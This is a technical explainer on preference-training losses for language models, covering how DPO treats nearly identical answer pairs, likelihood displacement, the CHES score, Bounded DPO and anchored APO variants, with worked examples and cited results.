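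**Discarding the least likely revisions.** This remedy needs the least compute, because it takes one pass of the target model over each answer. It seems to be untested, but *WPO* uses a milder version that multiplies each pair's loss by weights like the one above. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a proper correction would instead divide the answer's current probability by its probability under the model that produced the data. On Wang and colleagues' restated answers, *WPO*'s weighting raised Gemma-2's win rate from 68.4 to 75.7. But with Llama-3, weighting a mixture of its own and Qwen's answers did worse than plain DPO on its own answers alone.

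An average over tokens is a poor filter for minimal edits. In the 200-token example, the three improbable words would lower the weight only to about 0.84, but in a 20-token answer they would lower it to about 0.18. A cut-off would therefore remove corrected answers that are short and keep long ones with the same edits. It would also remove the most important corrections, those of facts the model has most thoroughly wrong. Checking each inserted token avoids both problems. If the improbable tokens belong to an embellishment, the builder can restore the original wording. If they state the corrected fact, the pair is worth keeping and may justify the SFT step.

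## What training does with two nearly identical answers

The DPO loss compares whole answers, but an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Splitting the loss by token shows which words of a revised pair the model learns from.

### Which words count

Let $a_t(y)$ be the change in the log-probability of token $t$ since training began, given the prompt and all the text before that token:

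$$a_t(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO margin appears as a sum of these changes, with $\beta$ scaling every token alike:

$$m = \beta\Big[\sum_{t} a_t(y_w) - \sum_{t} a_t(y_l)\Big].$$

In the bread example, the text before "oxygen" cancelled, and the same happens with any opening that two answers share. Each token in the opening follows the same text in both answers, so its change is the same and the two terms cancel. DPO therefore gets no signal from the shared opening and learns only from the first edited token onward. SFT on the corrected answer would train on every word, including those the model had already written.

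Identical words after the edit don't cancel in this way, because they follow different text. *TAB-PO* (2026), a paper on generating structured data, gives the example of punctuation and field names in JSON, which may match in both answers and still contribute to the gradient.

Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney, in the south-east" and a reviser changes only the city. After some training, the log-probabilities might change as follows (the figures are invented).

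| Part of the answer | Losing answer (Sydney) | Winning answer (Canberra) | Winning minus losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Australia is" | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| The city | −2.0 | +1.0 | 3.0 |
| ", in the south-east" | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Whole answer | −3.8 | −0.6 | 3.2 |

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is 0.32 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.55. Almost all of the margin comes from the name of the city. The opening has become less likely in both answers, which has no effect on the loss.

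The unchanged words after an edit seem to matter little in practice. *Projected Distillation* (2026), a paper on training with lightly edited answers, measures the shift in likelihood that the edits require, both over the whole answer and over the edited words alone. Across 2,249 training steps, the edited words accounted for 94 to 95 percent of the total shift, and the unchanged words after an edit made up the rest. Larger edits required larger shifts, though not in proportion.

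The earlier the first edit, the less text cancels exactly. In a 200-token answer, changing token 190 leaves 11 tokens in the loss, while changing token 10 leaves 191. Rephrasing the opening sentence therefore prevents exact cancellation in everything after it. GPT-4-turbo made large edits in the CLAIR pairs, so it probably did this often.

A builder can also drop the words after the edit. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) describes pairs that begin at the mistake. The prompt and the text up to the mistake become the context, the editor's replacement is the preferred continuation, and the model's original words are the dispreferred one. Moving the opening into the context doesn't change the DPO loss, because the opening's terms cancel between the two answers, but leaving out the later text does. An answer with three corrections gives three pairs. The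 method trains the model to imitate the replacements, and the paper leaves a comparison with DPO to future work.

### Both answers can become less likely

In the Australian example, the loss improved although the corrected answer fell to 55 percent of its earlier probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, meaning that the preference loss and the average log-probability of the winning answers both fall. The displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the winning ones, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

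*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an extreme case of training GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, for 1,000 passes over 100 preference pairs. The average log-probability of the winning answers fell from −247 to −308 and that of the losing answers from −259 to −437, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 129. Developers usually make only a few passes, so the effect would normally be smaller.

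Some reported cases of displacement don't meet the definition. *ACPO* (2026) reports displacement in an experiment on models that read images, where the implicit reward of the winning answers rose early in DPO training and then declined to about +2, while that of the losing answers fell to −25. If the reward has its usual definition, +2 means that the winning answers were still more probable than at the start of training.

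To find out where the lost probability goes, Razin and colleagues used a task with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They used SFT to teach the preferred token and then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during DPO, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
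|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

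Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could therefore make it say "Yes". Training it to prefer "Yes" to "No" was harmless by comparison, because the probability went to tokens such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. Razin and colleagues found similar results without the SFT step, and with IPO, a related loss, instead of DPO.

The cause is the way a model scores tokens. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$, and has another list for each token, the unembedding $W$. A token's score is the inner product of the two lists (multiply matching entries and add up the results), and a higher score means a higher probability. DPO pushes $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the difference between the unembeddings of the winning and losing tokens. If both tokens mean roughly "no", the subtraction removes most of their shared negative meaning, and moving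 $h$ in the remaining direction may raise the score of "Yes" more than that of "No".

As a toy example, suppose each list has two entries, one for how negative a word is and one for how plain, rather than emphatic, it is. Subtracting the list for "Never" from the list for "No" then gives (0, 3), so training raises only the second entry of $h$.

| Token | Unembedding | Probability at $h = (1, 1)$ | At $h = (1, 2)$ | At $h = (1, 8)$ |
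|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (3, 1) | 94.7% | 98.0% | 11.9% |
| Never | (3, −2) | 4.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Yes | (−3, 2) | 0.6% | 1.8% | 88.1% |

At first, the probability that "Never" loses goes to "No". But "Yes" lies further in the direction of training than "No", so it eventually becomes the most likely answer. By then the DPO loss, with $\beta$ at 0.1, has dropped to 0.12, so the training log would look excellent. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots the same pattern, in which the winning answer's log-probability rises slowly and then declines while the losing answer's falls throughout.

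Razin and colleagues prove a general version for one-token answers, in which the unembeddings train along with $h$. The winning token's probability is under more downward pressure the larger this quantity is:

$$W_w \cdot W_l + \sum_{z} \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\; W_z \cdot (W_w - W_l),$$

where $z$ runs over all the other tokens. The main term, $W_w \cdot W_l$, is large when the two tokens are similar. The sum is large when tokens that the model already finds likely point in the direction of the difference. Other terms push the winning token up, and displacement occurs when they are too weak to compensate.

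### Which pairs cause it

For longer answers, write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, which changes the winning answer's log-probability in proportion to

$$\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l.$$

The winning answer therefore becomes less likely if pushing the losing answer down hurts it more than its own upward push helps.

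*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses training on two answers that differ in one token. If the last token differs, the winning answer becomes more likely and the losing one less likely, as intended. If the differing token is in the middle, with identical text on both sides, both answers are likely to lose probability after one step. The same words in nearly the same context have strongly correlated gradients, so lowering their probability in the losing answer also lowers it in the winning one.

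The reassuring result for the last token is hard to reconcile with the No and Never experiment, where the answers are one token long and so also differ only in their last token. Razin and colleagues prove that displacement can't happen to one-token answers if the hidden embedding stays fixed, so the last-token result may depend on a similar simplification. If that result does hold, pairs that stop right after the correction should be safer than pairs of full answers.

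Computing gradients for every pair is expensive. Razin and colleagues propose a substitute, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. The model produces one hidden embedding before each token of an answer. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums of these embeddings over the winning and losing answers,

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

The CHES score has the form of the gradient condition with the sign reversed, so a higher score predicts more displacement. In the theorem behind it, each product of embeddings has a coefficient between −2 and 2. Most of these coefficients were positive in practice, and CHES sets them all to one. Scoring a dataset takes one pass of the model over the data.

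They tested the score on UltraFeedback and on AlpacaFarm, another public preference dataset, with the same three models. For each model, they ranked the pairs by CHES, took five sets of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each set separately. On UltraFeedback, for every model, each higher-scoring set produced more displacement than the one below it. Winning answers gained probability in the lowest set and lost much of it in the highest.

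Length may explain part of this success, since the losing answer was often longer than the winning one in high-scoring pairs. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99 percent of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, so a longer losing answer raises the score by adding positive terms. Correcting an answer by deleting an invented object also leaves the losing answer longer than the winning one.

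According to Razin and colleagues, earlier work by Pal and colleagues showed in controlled settings that pairs with a small edit distance can cause displacement. The claim has since spread, and Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025) repeat it in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* as a reason for their choice of loss. But when Razin and colleagues ranked the same pairs by normalised edit distance, the ranking did not predict displacement. The winning answers gained probability at almost every level of similarity, and the few decreases were minor.

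Both findings may be right. UltraFeedback contains about 60,000 pairs of separately written answers, and even the 512 closest pairs may differ by far more than a corrected word. The test shows that edit distance is a poor guide to ordinary preference data, but it may not have included pairs as similar as those in which Pal and colleagues found problems.

A small difference in quality is separate from a small difference in wording. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two answers' ratings and ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The group with the smallest gap gave the worst results, and they suggest that nearly identical answers produce unstable gradients. Their experiment doesn't test that explanation, because two answers with similar ratings can have no sentence in common, and a one-word correction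 can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

### Training to refuse that produced compliance

Razin and colleagues also tried a realistic task, training models to refuse unsafe requests. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and sampled two answers to each from the model. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over other answers, and if both answers were of the same kind, a general reward model chose the preferred one. For over 70 percent of the prompts, both answers were refusals.

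DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. These are the rates on the training prompts, and the drops on held-out prompts were similar. As in the one-word experiments, training a model to prefer one refusal over another made it refuse less often.

The next test used a length-normalised version of CHES, which divides each sum of embeddings by the number of tokens. DPO on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term to the loss and keeping all the data also prevented the drop, but raised the rate less. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5 percent, but beyond that the refusal rates fell again. The pairs with high scores were mostly those with two refusals or two non-refusals, and training on either kind alone lowered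 the refusal rate.

Displacement can also push a model towards refusing too much. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, ran DPO on eight families of open models with PKU-Safe-RLHF, a public safety dataset. In Gemma-2, the model whose probabilities they plot, the winning answers became much less likely. Across the eight families, DPO was still among the best methods for making models resist harmful requests, but the models also refused more harmless requests and wrote worse answers. Their models began as base models with only brief instruction training, and the pairs came from an existing dataset, whereas Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refused most of the prompts, so its pairs mostly contrasted one refusal with another.

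### What to expect from revised pairs

Razin and colleagues advise developers to choose pairs whose answers are clearly distinct, which is nearly the opposite of minimal revision. Their score points the same way. If a pair has average hidden embeddings $\bar h_w$ and $\bar h_l$, its length-normalised CHES, averaged over the two possible labels, is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \bar h_w - \bar h_l \rVert^2.$$

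Scores are therefore negative on average and approach zero as the answers become more alike. Nearly identical answers would tend to rank among the riskiest pairs, and a filter that keeps the lowest 5 percent would discard them. Two answers that differ only in their last token score exactly zero, because the model computes each hidden embedding from the text before it. A sound one-word correction at the end of an answer can therefore get the same score as a choice between "No" and "Never".

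None of the pairs in those experiments came from revision, however, so applying the results to revised pairs is an inference, and there are reasons to doubt it. When both answers to an unsafe request were refusals, the label had nothing to do with refusing. It came from the reward model's score, and breaking ties at random led to similar results. In a sound revised pair, by contrast, the difference between the answers is what the builder wants to teach.

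The preferred tokens in the table also started at higher probabilities, between 0.65 and 0.99, whereas a corrected word often starts as one the model would hardly ever write. In the theorem, the less probable the winning token is, the stronger the upward push on it. A probability of one in 100,000 also can't fall by much.

A likelier failure is that the model replaces its old mistake with a new one. If DPO makes "Sydney" improbable, other answers must gain the probability it loses, and "Melbourne" could gain more than "Canberra". Razin and colleagues note that almost any displacement is catastrophic in mathematics, because only a few answers are correct. The same applies to most factual corrections.

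A builder can watch for both problems by setting aside some revised pairs and, during training, separately recording the log-probabilities of the shared opening, the removed words, the inserted words and the text after the edit. If the opening's log-probability falls steadily, training is damaging text that nobody wanted to change. Sampling new answers to the same prompts shows how often the model repeats its old error, gives the correction or makes a different mistake.

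### Changing the loss

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) attribute displacement to the loss itself. DPO can minimize its loss by reducing the losing answer's probability to zero, even if the winning answer also becomes less likely. They examine two common fixes and propose a third.

Adding an SFT term with weight $\alpha$ to the DPO loss directly raises the probability of the winning answer. The strength of this push stays constant, while DPO's starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the SFT push is at least 20 times as strong. For a revised pair, the SFT term restores a training signal on the opening that the two answers share, but training then consists mostly of imitating the whole corrected answer and is much less concentrated on the edit.

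DPO-Positive, the loss that Ociepa and colleagues adopted, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the winning answer is less probable than it was at the start of training. The strength of the penalty varies between implementations. In the formula that Ociepa and colleagues print, with $\beta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 2.5$, a unit of lost log-probability lowers the margin 50 times as much as a unit of gap raises it. In the version that Cho and colleagues analyse, $\beta$ scales the penalty too, and the factor is only 2.5. Cho and colleagues object that the penalty becomes substantial only when the winning answer's probability is close to zero, and that removing the losing answer still minimises the loss. The Polish model that Ociepa and colleagues trained isn't evidence of how well the penalty works on minimal edits, because they discarded pairs whose ratings differed by less than two points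 out of ten.

Cho and colleagues' own loss, Bounded DPO, replaces the losing answer's current probability with a mixture of its current and starting probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x).$$

The mixture can't fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$, so suppressing the losing answer earns only a limited reward. If the loss never rises during training, the ratio of the winning answer's probability to the mixture never drops below its starting value, and it follows that

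$$\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \ge (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x).$$

Cho and colleagues prove that, for a dataset with a single pair, the winning answer keeps at least half of its starting probability when $\lambda$ is 0.5. This lower bound applies only to the answer as a whole. If the inserted words in a revised pair became 1,000 times more probable, the shared opening could become up to 2,000 times less probable without violating the bound.

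Other proposals keep the pairs as they are and change the regularisation. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for alternatives to the KL penalty, and APO's objectives set the direction in which each answer should move. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that displacement is concentrated on outlier tokens and adds a regulariser that acts mostly on low-likelihood tokens. Those tokens would include the correction in a revised pair, so the regulariser might slow the change the model is meant to learn.

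Weighting individual tokens suits revised pairs better, because the builder knows which words the reviser changed. *TD-DPO* (2026), a method for making a model less sycophantic in conversations about autism therapy, finds the edited spans by repeatedly extracting the longest stretch of text that both answers share. It then reweights only the losing answer's tokens, so that the penalty falls mainly on the error. *GAW-PO* (2026) also adjusts the penalty on each losing token, but according to how closely the token's gradient aligns with the gradients of winning answers, both in the same pair and across the dataset. It can therefore penalize a word less if it matters to good answers elsewhere, even if the reviser removed it here.

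Giving the shared words less weight in the losing answer than in the winning one has a useful side effect. The terms for the shared opening no longer cancel, and the remainder raises the opening's probability, much as a weak SFT term would. *TAB-PO* gets a similar result more selectively, by raising the probability of only those words in the winning answer that the model is unsure of, including words in the shared opening.

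## Objectives that fix which way each answer should move

DPO-Positive, Bounded DPO and an added SFT term all protect the probability of the winning answer. That makes sense only if the winning answer should become more likely. A preference label shows only that it is better than the losing answer, and both may be worse than what the target model usually writes.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give an example in which the winning answers score 8 out of 10 and the losing answers score 6. Training on these pairs may harm a model that usually writes 9s but should improve one that usually writes 5s, even though the labels and the DPO loss are identical in both cases. Public data can easily create the first situation. About 80 percent of the winning answers in UltraFeedback came from models that rank below Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes.

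To fix this, they propose Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a family of losses that widen the gap between the two implicit rewards and also constrain where at least one of them ends up.

### Three anchored losses

Write $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the winning and losing answers. Both start at zero, and a positive reward means that the answer has become more probable since training began. The first loss, APO-zero, is

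$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l).$$

It falls as the winning answer becomes more probable and as the losing answer becomes less probable, with zero as the anchor for both. The second loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

The objective's first term falls as the winning answer becomes less probable, and its second falls as the margin grows. Minimizing the sum lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers the losing answer's probability more.

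D'Oosterlinck and colleagues derive a third loss from Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), an earlier method that trains on single answers labelled good or bad. Their paired version is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO-pair}} = -\sigma(r_w - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}) - \sigma(\beta\,\mathrm{KL} - r_l),$$

where KL is the divergence between the model in training and the starting model. It is zero at first and grows as the model moves away. The loss pushes the winning reward above this moving anchor and the losing reward below it. The winning reward must therefore become positive, but the losing reward can satisfy the loss with either sign.

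Because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, paired KTO with a KL term of zero equals APO-zero minus 1. The two losses therefore move the model in the same direction at the start of training and differ only as the KL term, which is KTO's anchor, rises.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that DPO can widen the margin in three ways. In the table, the rewards differ by 2 in every row, and the last column assumes that $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ has reached 1.

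| Change in probability | $r_w$ | $r_l$ | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down | Paired KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers less probable | −1 | −3 | 0.127 | −0.222 | −0.612 | −1.101 |
| Winning more, losing less | 1 | −1 | 0.127 | −0.462 | −0.150 | −1.381 |
| Both answers more probable | 3 | 1 | 0.127 | −0.222 | 0.072 | −1.381 |

The losses have different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. DPO gives all three models the same loss, so they can't be distinguished from a training log that records only that loss. The APO-zero loss is lowest for the second model, and the APO-down loss is lowest for the first. The paired KTO loss is equally low for the second and third because it allows a losing answer to become more probable, as long as that answer's reward is no higher than the anchor.

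With $\beta$ at 0.1, the first two rows have the same DPO loss, but their changes in the winning answer's probability differ by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. For a revised pair, a builder normally wants only the outcome in the second row.

### How the push fades

Let $\delta(z) = \sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z))$, the slope of the sigmoid curve. It is largest at zero, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.197 at $\pm 1$, 0.105 at $\pm 2$ and 0.045 at $\pm 3$. APO-zero moves the parameters in the direction

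$$\beta\,\big[\delta(r_w)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \delta(r_l)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

Each answer has its own factor, which shrinks as that answer's reward moves away from zero in either direction. In DPO, the two answers share one factor, which depends only on the margin.

Suppose training has lowered the losing answer's reward to −5 while the winning answer's is still zero. The shared factor in DPO is then 0.007, so training on the pair has nearly stopped. APO-zero has also nearly stopped pushing the losing answer down, but it still pushes the winning answer up with a factor of 0.25, about 37 times as strongly as DPO.

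D'Oosterlinck and colleagues cite an argument by KTO's developers that this fading makes optimization more robust. One plausible benefit is that a mislabelled pair stops affecting the model after its rewards have moved far in the wrong direction. But a good pair can lose its influence in the same way. If other pairs push the reward of a sound winning answer down to −5, APO-zero does almost nothing to raise it.

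Fading also limits how much APO-zero can help with improbable corrections. In the earlier example of three improbable inserted tokens, DPO's factor dropped to less than a quarter of its initial value. APO-zero's would drop only to 40 percent, but the model would still rarely write the correction when the push weakened.

For paired KTO, the same curve peaks at the anchor instead of zero. If the anchor has risen to 1, a winning answer with a reward of 1 gets the full factor of 0.25, while a losing answer with a reward of −1 gets only 0.105. As training continues, paired KTO therefore concentrates more on raising winning answers than APO-zero does.

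APO-down is less straightforward. Its direction is

$$\beta\,\big[\big(\delta(r_w - r_l) - \delta(r_w)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \delta(r_w - r_l)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

At the start, the two parts of the winning answer's factor cancel, so APO-down pushes only the losing answer. As the margin grows, the first part shrinks and the net push on the winning answer becomes downward. That push is upward only if the winning answer's reward has moved away from zero by more than the margin.

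### The text that both answers share

When the two answers in a revised pair share an opening, the net push on it is the sum of their factors. DPO's factors always cancel, but those of the other losses may not. The table gives the factors as multiples of $\beta$, first at the start of training and then after both answers have become less probable, with rewards of −1 and −3.

| Loss | Start: winning | Start: losing | Start: shared opening | Later: winning | Later: losing | Later: shared opening |
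|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | +0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |
| APO-zero | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.20 | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| APO-down | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

With APO-zero, the push on the shared opening is $\delta(r_w) - \delta(r_l)$. If both answers have become less probable, the losing answer's reward is usually further from zero, so its factor is smaller and APO-zero pushes the opening's probability back up. This correction, which DPO lacks, works only while the rewards are moderate, since both factors are close to zero at rewards of −5 and −7.

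With APO-down, the push on the opening is $-\delta(r_w)$, which is always negative and is strongest at the first step. In a revised pair, the target model wrote the opening and the reviser left it unchanged, so APO-down trains the model away from its own good text. This may help explain why D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on CLAIR pairs with APO-down made it worse, though larger edits elsewhere in those answers must also have contributed.

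### Why DPO falls in between

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked rewards on held-out pairs during training. APO-zero always produced the highest rewards and APO-down the lowest. DPO behaved like APO-zero in the first steps, with high rewards, and like APO-down for the rest of training. This pattern held for every dataset, whether or not the winning answers were better than the model's own.

The DPO loss is equal in all three rows of the first table, so it favours none of them. The final rewards depend on the model and the pairs, including through the likelihood displacement covered above. Cho and colleagues suggest that rewards drift downward because the logarithm is steepest near zero, so a small cut in the probability of an already improbable losing answer widens the margin a lot. If the winning answer has a probability of 0.4 and the losing one 0.1, lowering the second by 0.05 widens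 the log-ratio about six times as much as raising the first by 0.05.

This explanation fits CLAIR pairs poorly. Their losing answers were more probable than their winning ones both before and after training, so by the same arithmetic the winning answers should have been easier to raise. Correlated gradients between similar answers are a more plausible explanation for revised pairs, but D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw the drift in dissimilar pairs too.

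### Choosing between them

The direction in which each objective moves the answers determines which pairs it suits. APO-zero suits pairs whose winning answers are better than what the target model usually writes, and APO-down suits pairs whose winning answers are worse. This rule matched the benchmark results for CLAIR pairs and for UltraFeedback's existing pairs. It didn't help with Stronger Preferred pairs, whose winning answers were also better than the model's own. Plain SFT beat every contrastive loss on those pairs.

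D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also use the rule to explain why KTO gave good results without an SFT step first, while DPO benefited from one. KTO already raises the probability of the winning answers, which DPO doesn't guarantee. By the same reasoning, a builder who trains on revised pairs with APO-zero may have less need for the SFT step that Yang and colleagues added. It also follows that a KTO-style loss can make a strong model worse if the winning answers are poor.

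A pair of answers sampled from other models needs to be checked separately against the quality of the target model's own answers. A sound revision already improves on an answer the target model wrote, so APO-zero is the natural choice when the reviser is stronger than the target model.

One sample can be unrepresentative, though. If a model answers a question correctly nine times out of ten, the builder may still draw the one wrong answer, and a reviser may fix the error but leave the answer clumsier than the other nine. Revising only answers that fail a test makes such draws more common. To check for them, a builder can sample a few more answers to some of the prompts and have a judge compare them blind with the revisions. If the judge usually prefers the new answers, APO-down isn't the solution, because it would also suppress the text that the original and the revision share. Dropping those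 pairs is simpler.

Real datasets mix good and bad winning answers, so no single loss suits every pair. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest, for future work, choosing the APO variant for each pair by scoring the pairs with an off-the-shelf reward model before training, but they leave the details open. A workable version could score the winning answer and several new answers from the target model, then apply APO-zero if the winning answer scores above the average of the new ones and APO-down otherwise. With four new answers per prompt, this takes four generations and five scores for every pair.

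This version would probably work better for sampled pairs than for minimally revised ones. Correcting one date may change a reward model's score less than making the tone friendlier, so choosing by score could assign a sound correction to APO-down. A fact check is a better guide for revised pairs.

### Single answers without a partner

The original KTO needs no pairs. According to *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), each example is one answer labeled desirable or undesirable, and the loss weights each class separately. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues work only with pairs, but they argue that anchoring also matters for unpaired data because desirability is relative to the model. An answer that is a good example for a weak model may be a bad one for a stronger model, which a fixed label doesn't reflect.

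APO-zero splits easily into an unpaired form because one of its terms depends only on the winning answer and the other only on the losing answer. A desirable answer contributes $-\sigma(r)$ and an undesirable one $+\sigma(r)$. APO-down doesn't split this way because its second term depends on the margin.

There is little reason to break up revised pairs. If the two answers are in different training batches, one step raises the probability of their shared opening and another lowers it, and the two changes cancel only roughly. An unpaired objective could still use the answers that a reviser returned unchanged, which can't form a pair. Each counts as a desirable example, but it is only as good as what the model already writes, so the gain may be small.

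### Rivals that add an SFT term or a margin

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues regard losses that add an SFT term as members of the APO family, since the term raises the probability of the winning answer. They object that such losses raise it regardless of the answer's quality and cannot lower it when the answer is worse than the model's own.

The SFT term is also much cruder than APO-zero, and it has a weight, $\alpha$, that must be tuned, while APO-zero has no such weight. Apart from a constant, the SFT term equals $-\alpha r_w/\beta$. With $\alpha$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, moving from the first row of the table of losses to the second lowers the SFT term by 20 and APO-zero by 0.24. Cho and colleagues mapped the combined loss for a hypothetical pair at several values of $\alpha$. At 0.01 and 0.1 it behaved like DPO, at 1 it worked as intended, and at 10 it pulled the model far from its starting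 point.

Adding a margin to the DPO loss doesn't fix which way each answer should move. The loss becomes $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - \gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is either a fixed number or larger for pairs that differ more in quality. If $\gamma$ is 1, the loss is 0.313 in all three rows. Other methods adjust $\beta$ for each batch, with a similar purpose. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues consider these methods complementary to APO, because they control how much the model changes.

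Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025) combine the two ideas in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*. Their loss, APO-hinge-zero, moves answers in the same directions as APO-zero, but pushes each one with constant strength until its reward has moved a set distance, and then stops. They wanted to concentrate training on pairs the model hadn't yet learned, but they report that its rewards rarely moved the full distance, so the cut-off had little effect.

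### Tests by other groups

Yao and colleagues also compared existing losses on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval against an older OpenAI model.

| Training | Win rate (%) | Win rate adjusted for length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 16.4 |
| DPO | 34.4 | 15.0 |
| APO-zero | 34.0 | 15.7 |
| APO-hinge-zero | 36.0 | 17.1 |

The win rates have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the results don't show a clear difference between APO-zero and DPO. After the adjustment for length, both win rates are slightly below the untrained model's.

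Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) ran a more informative test in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, training two models that generate speech as a sequence of tokens. Each preference pair set the model's own speech against better "expert" speech, either a human recording or the output of a stronger system, Qwen3-TTS. These pairs resemble Stronger Preferred pairs more than revised ones. The table gives the word error rate (the percentage of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong) and the change in the log-probability per token of the expert speech.

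| Model, expert and $\beta$ | Error rate: untrained | DPO | APO-zero | Expert log-probability: DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, recordings, 0.1 | 3.87 | 4.59 | 3.73 | −0.348 | +0.083 |
| CosyVoice, recordings, 0.01 | 3.87 | 29.78 | 3.77 | −3.473 | +0.056 |
| CosyVoice, Qwen3-TTS, 0.1 | 3.87 | 3.27 | 3.32 | −0.318 | +0.152 |
| GPT-SoVITS, recordings, 0.1 | 9.50 | 18.12 | 11.78 | −0.685 | +0.138 |
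| GPT-SoVITS, Qwen3-TTS, 0.1 | 9.50 | 7.54 | 6.73 | −0.033 | +0.235 |

In all five settings, APO-zero raised the probability of the expert speech and DPO lowered it. So the directions D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed into the loss also hold for other models and another kind of data. APO-zero was also much less sensitive to $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 lets probabilities move ten times as far for the same reward, and at that setting DPO ruined the model's speech.

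Making the expert answer more probable did not guarantee better speech. With GPT-SoVITS and human recordings, APO-zero made the expert speech more probable but raised the error rate above the untrained model's on one test set. On a second test set, the rate fell from 4.27 to 3.83 percent. With CosyVoice and Qwen3-TTS, DPO did as well as APO-zero even though it made the expert speech less probable.

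The quality of the winning answers may account for some of this. Human recordings lost most of their intelligibility advantage when Vu and colleagues converted them into CosyVoice's tokens, while the Qwen3-TTS speech kept its advantage. CosyVoice gained more from APO-zero with the better winning answers, as the selection rule would predict. These are mostly single measurements, and Vu and colleagues don't claim that the differences are statistically significant. Noise Contrastive Alignment, another loss that treats the two answers separately, did about as well as APO-zero with CosyVoice and recordings, so the benefit may come from anchoring in general.

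The AI company Hugging Face used APO to train the 3-billion-parameter model described in *SmolLM3* (2025). The developers repeat the claim that APO's loss is more stable than DPO's. They also report that APO scored higher in internal tests, but give no figures. In the preference pairs for the model's reasoning mode, the preferred answer always came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected answer from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

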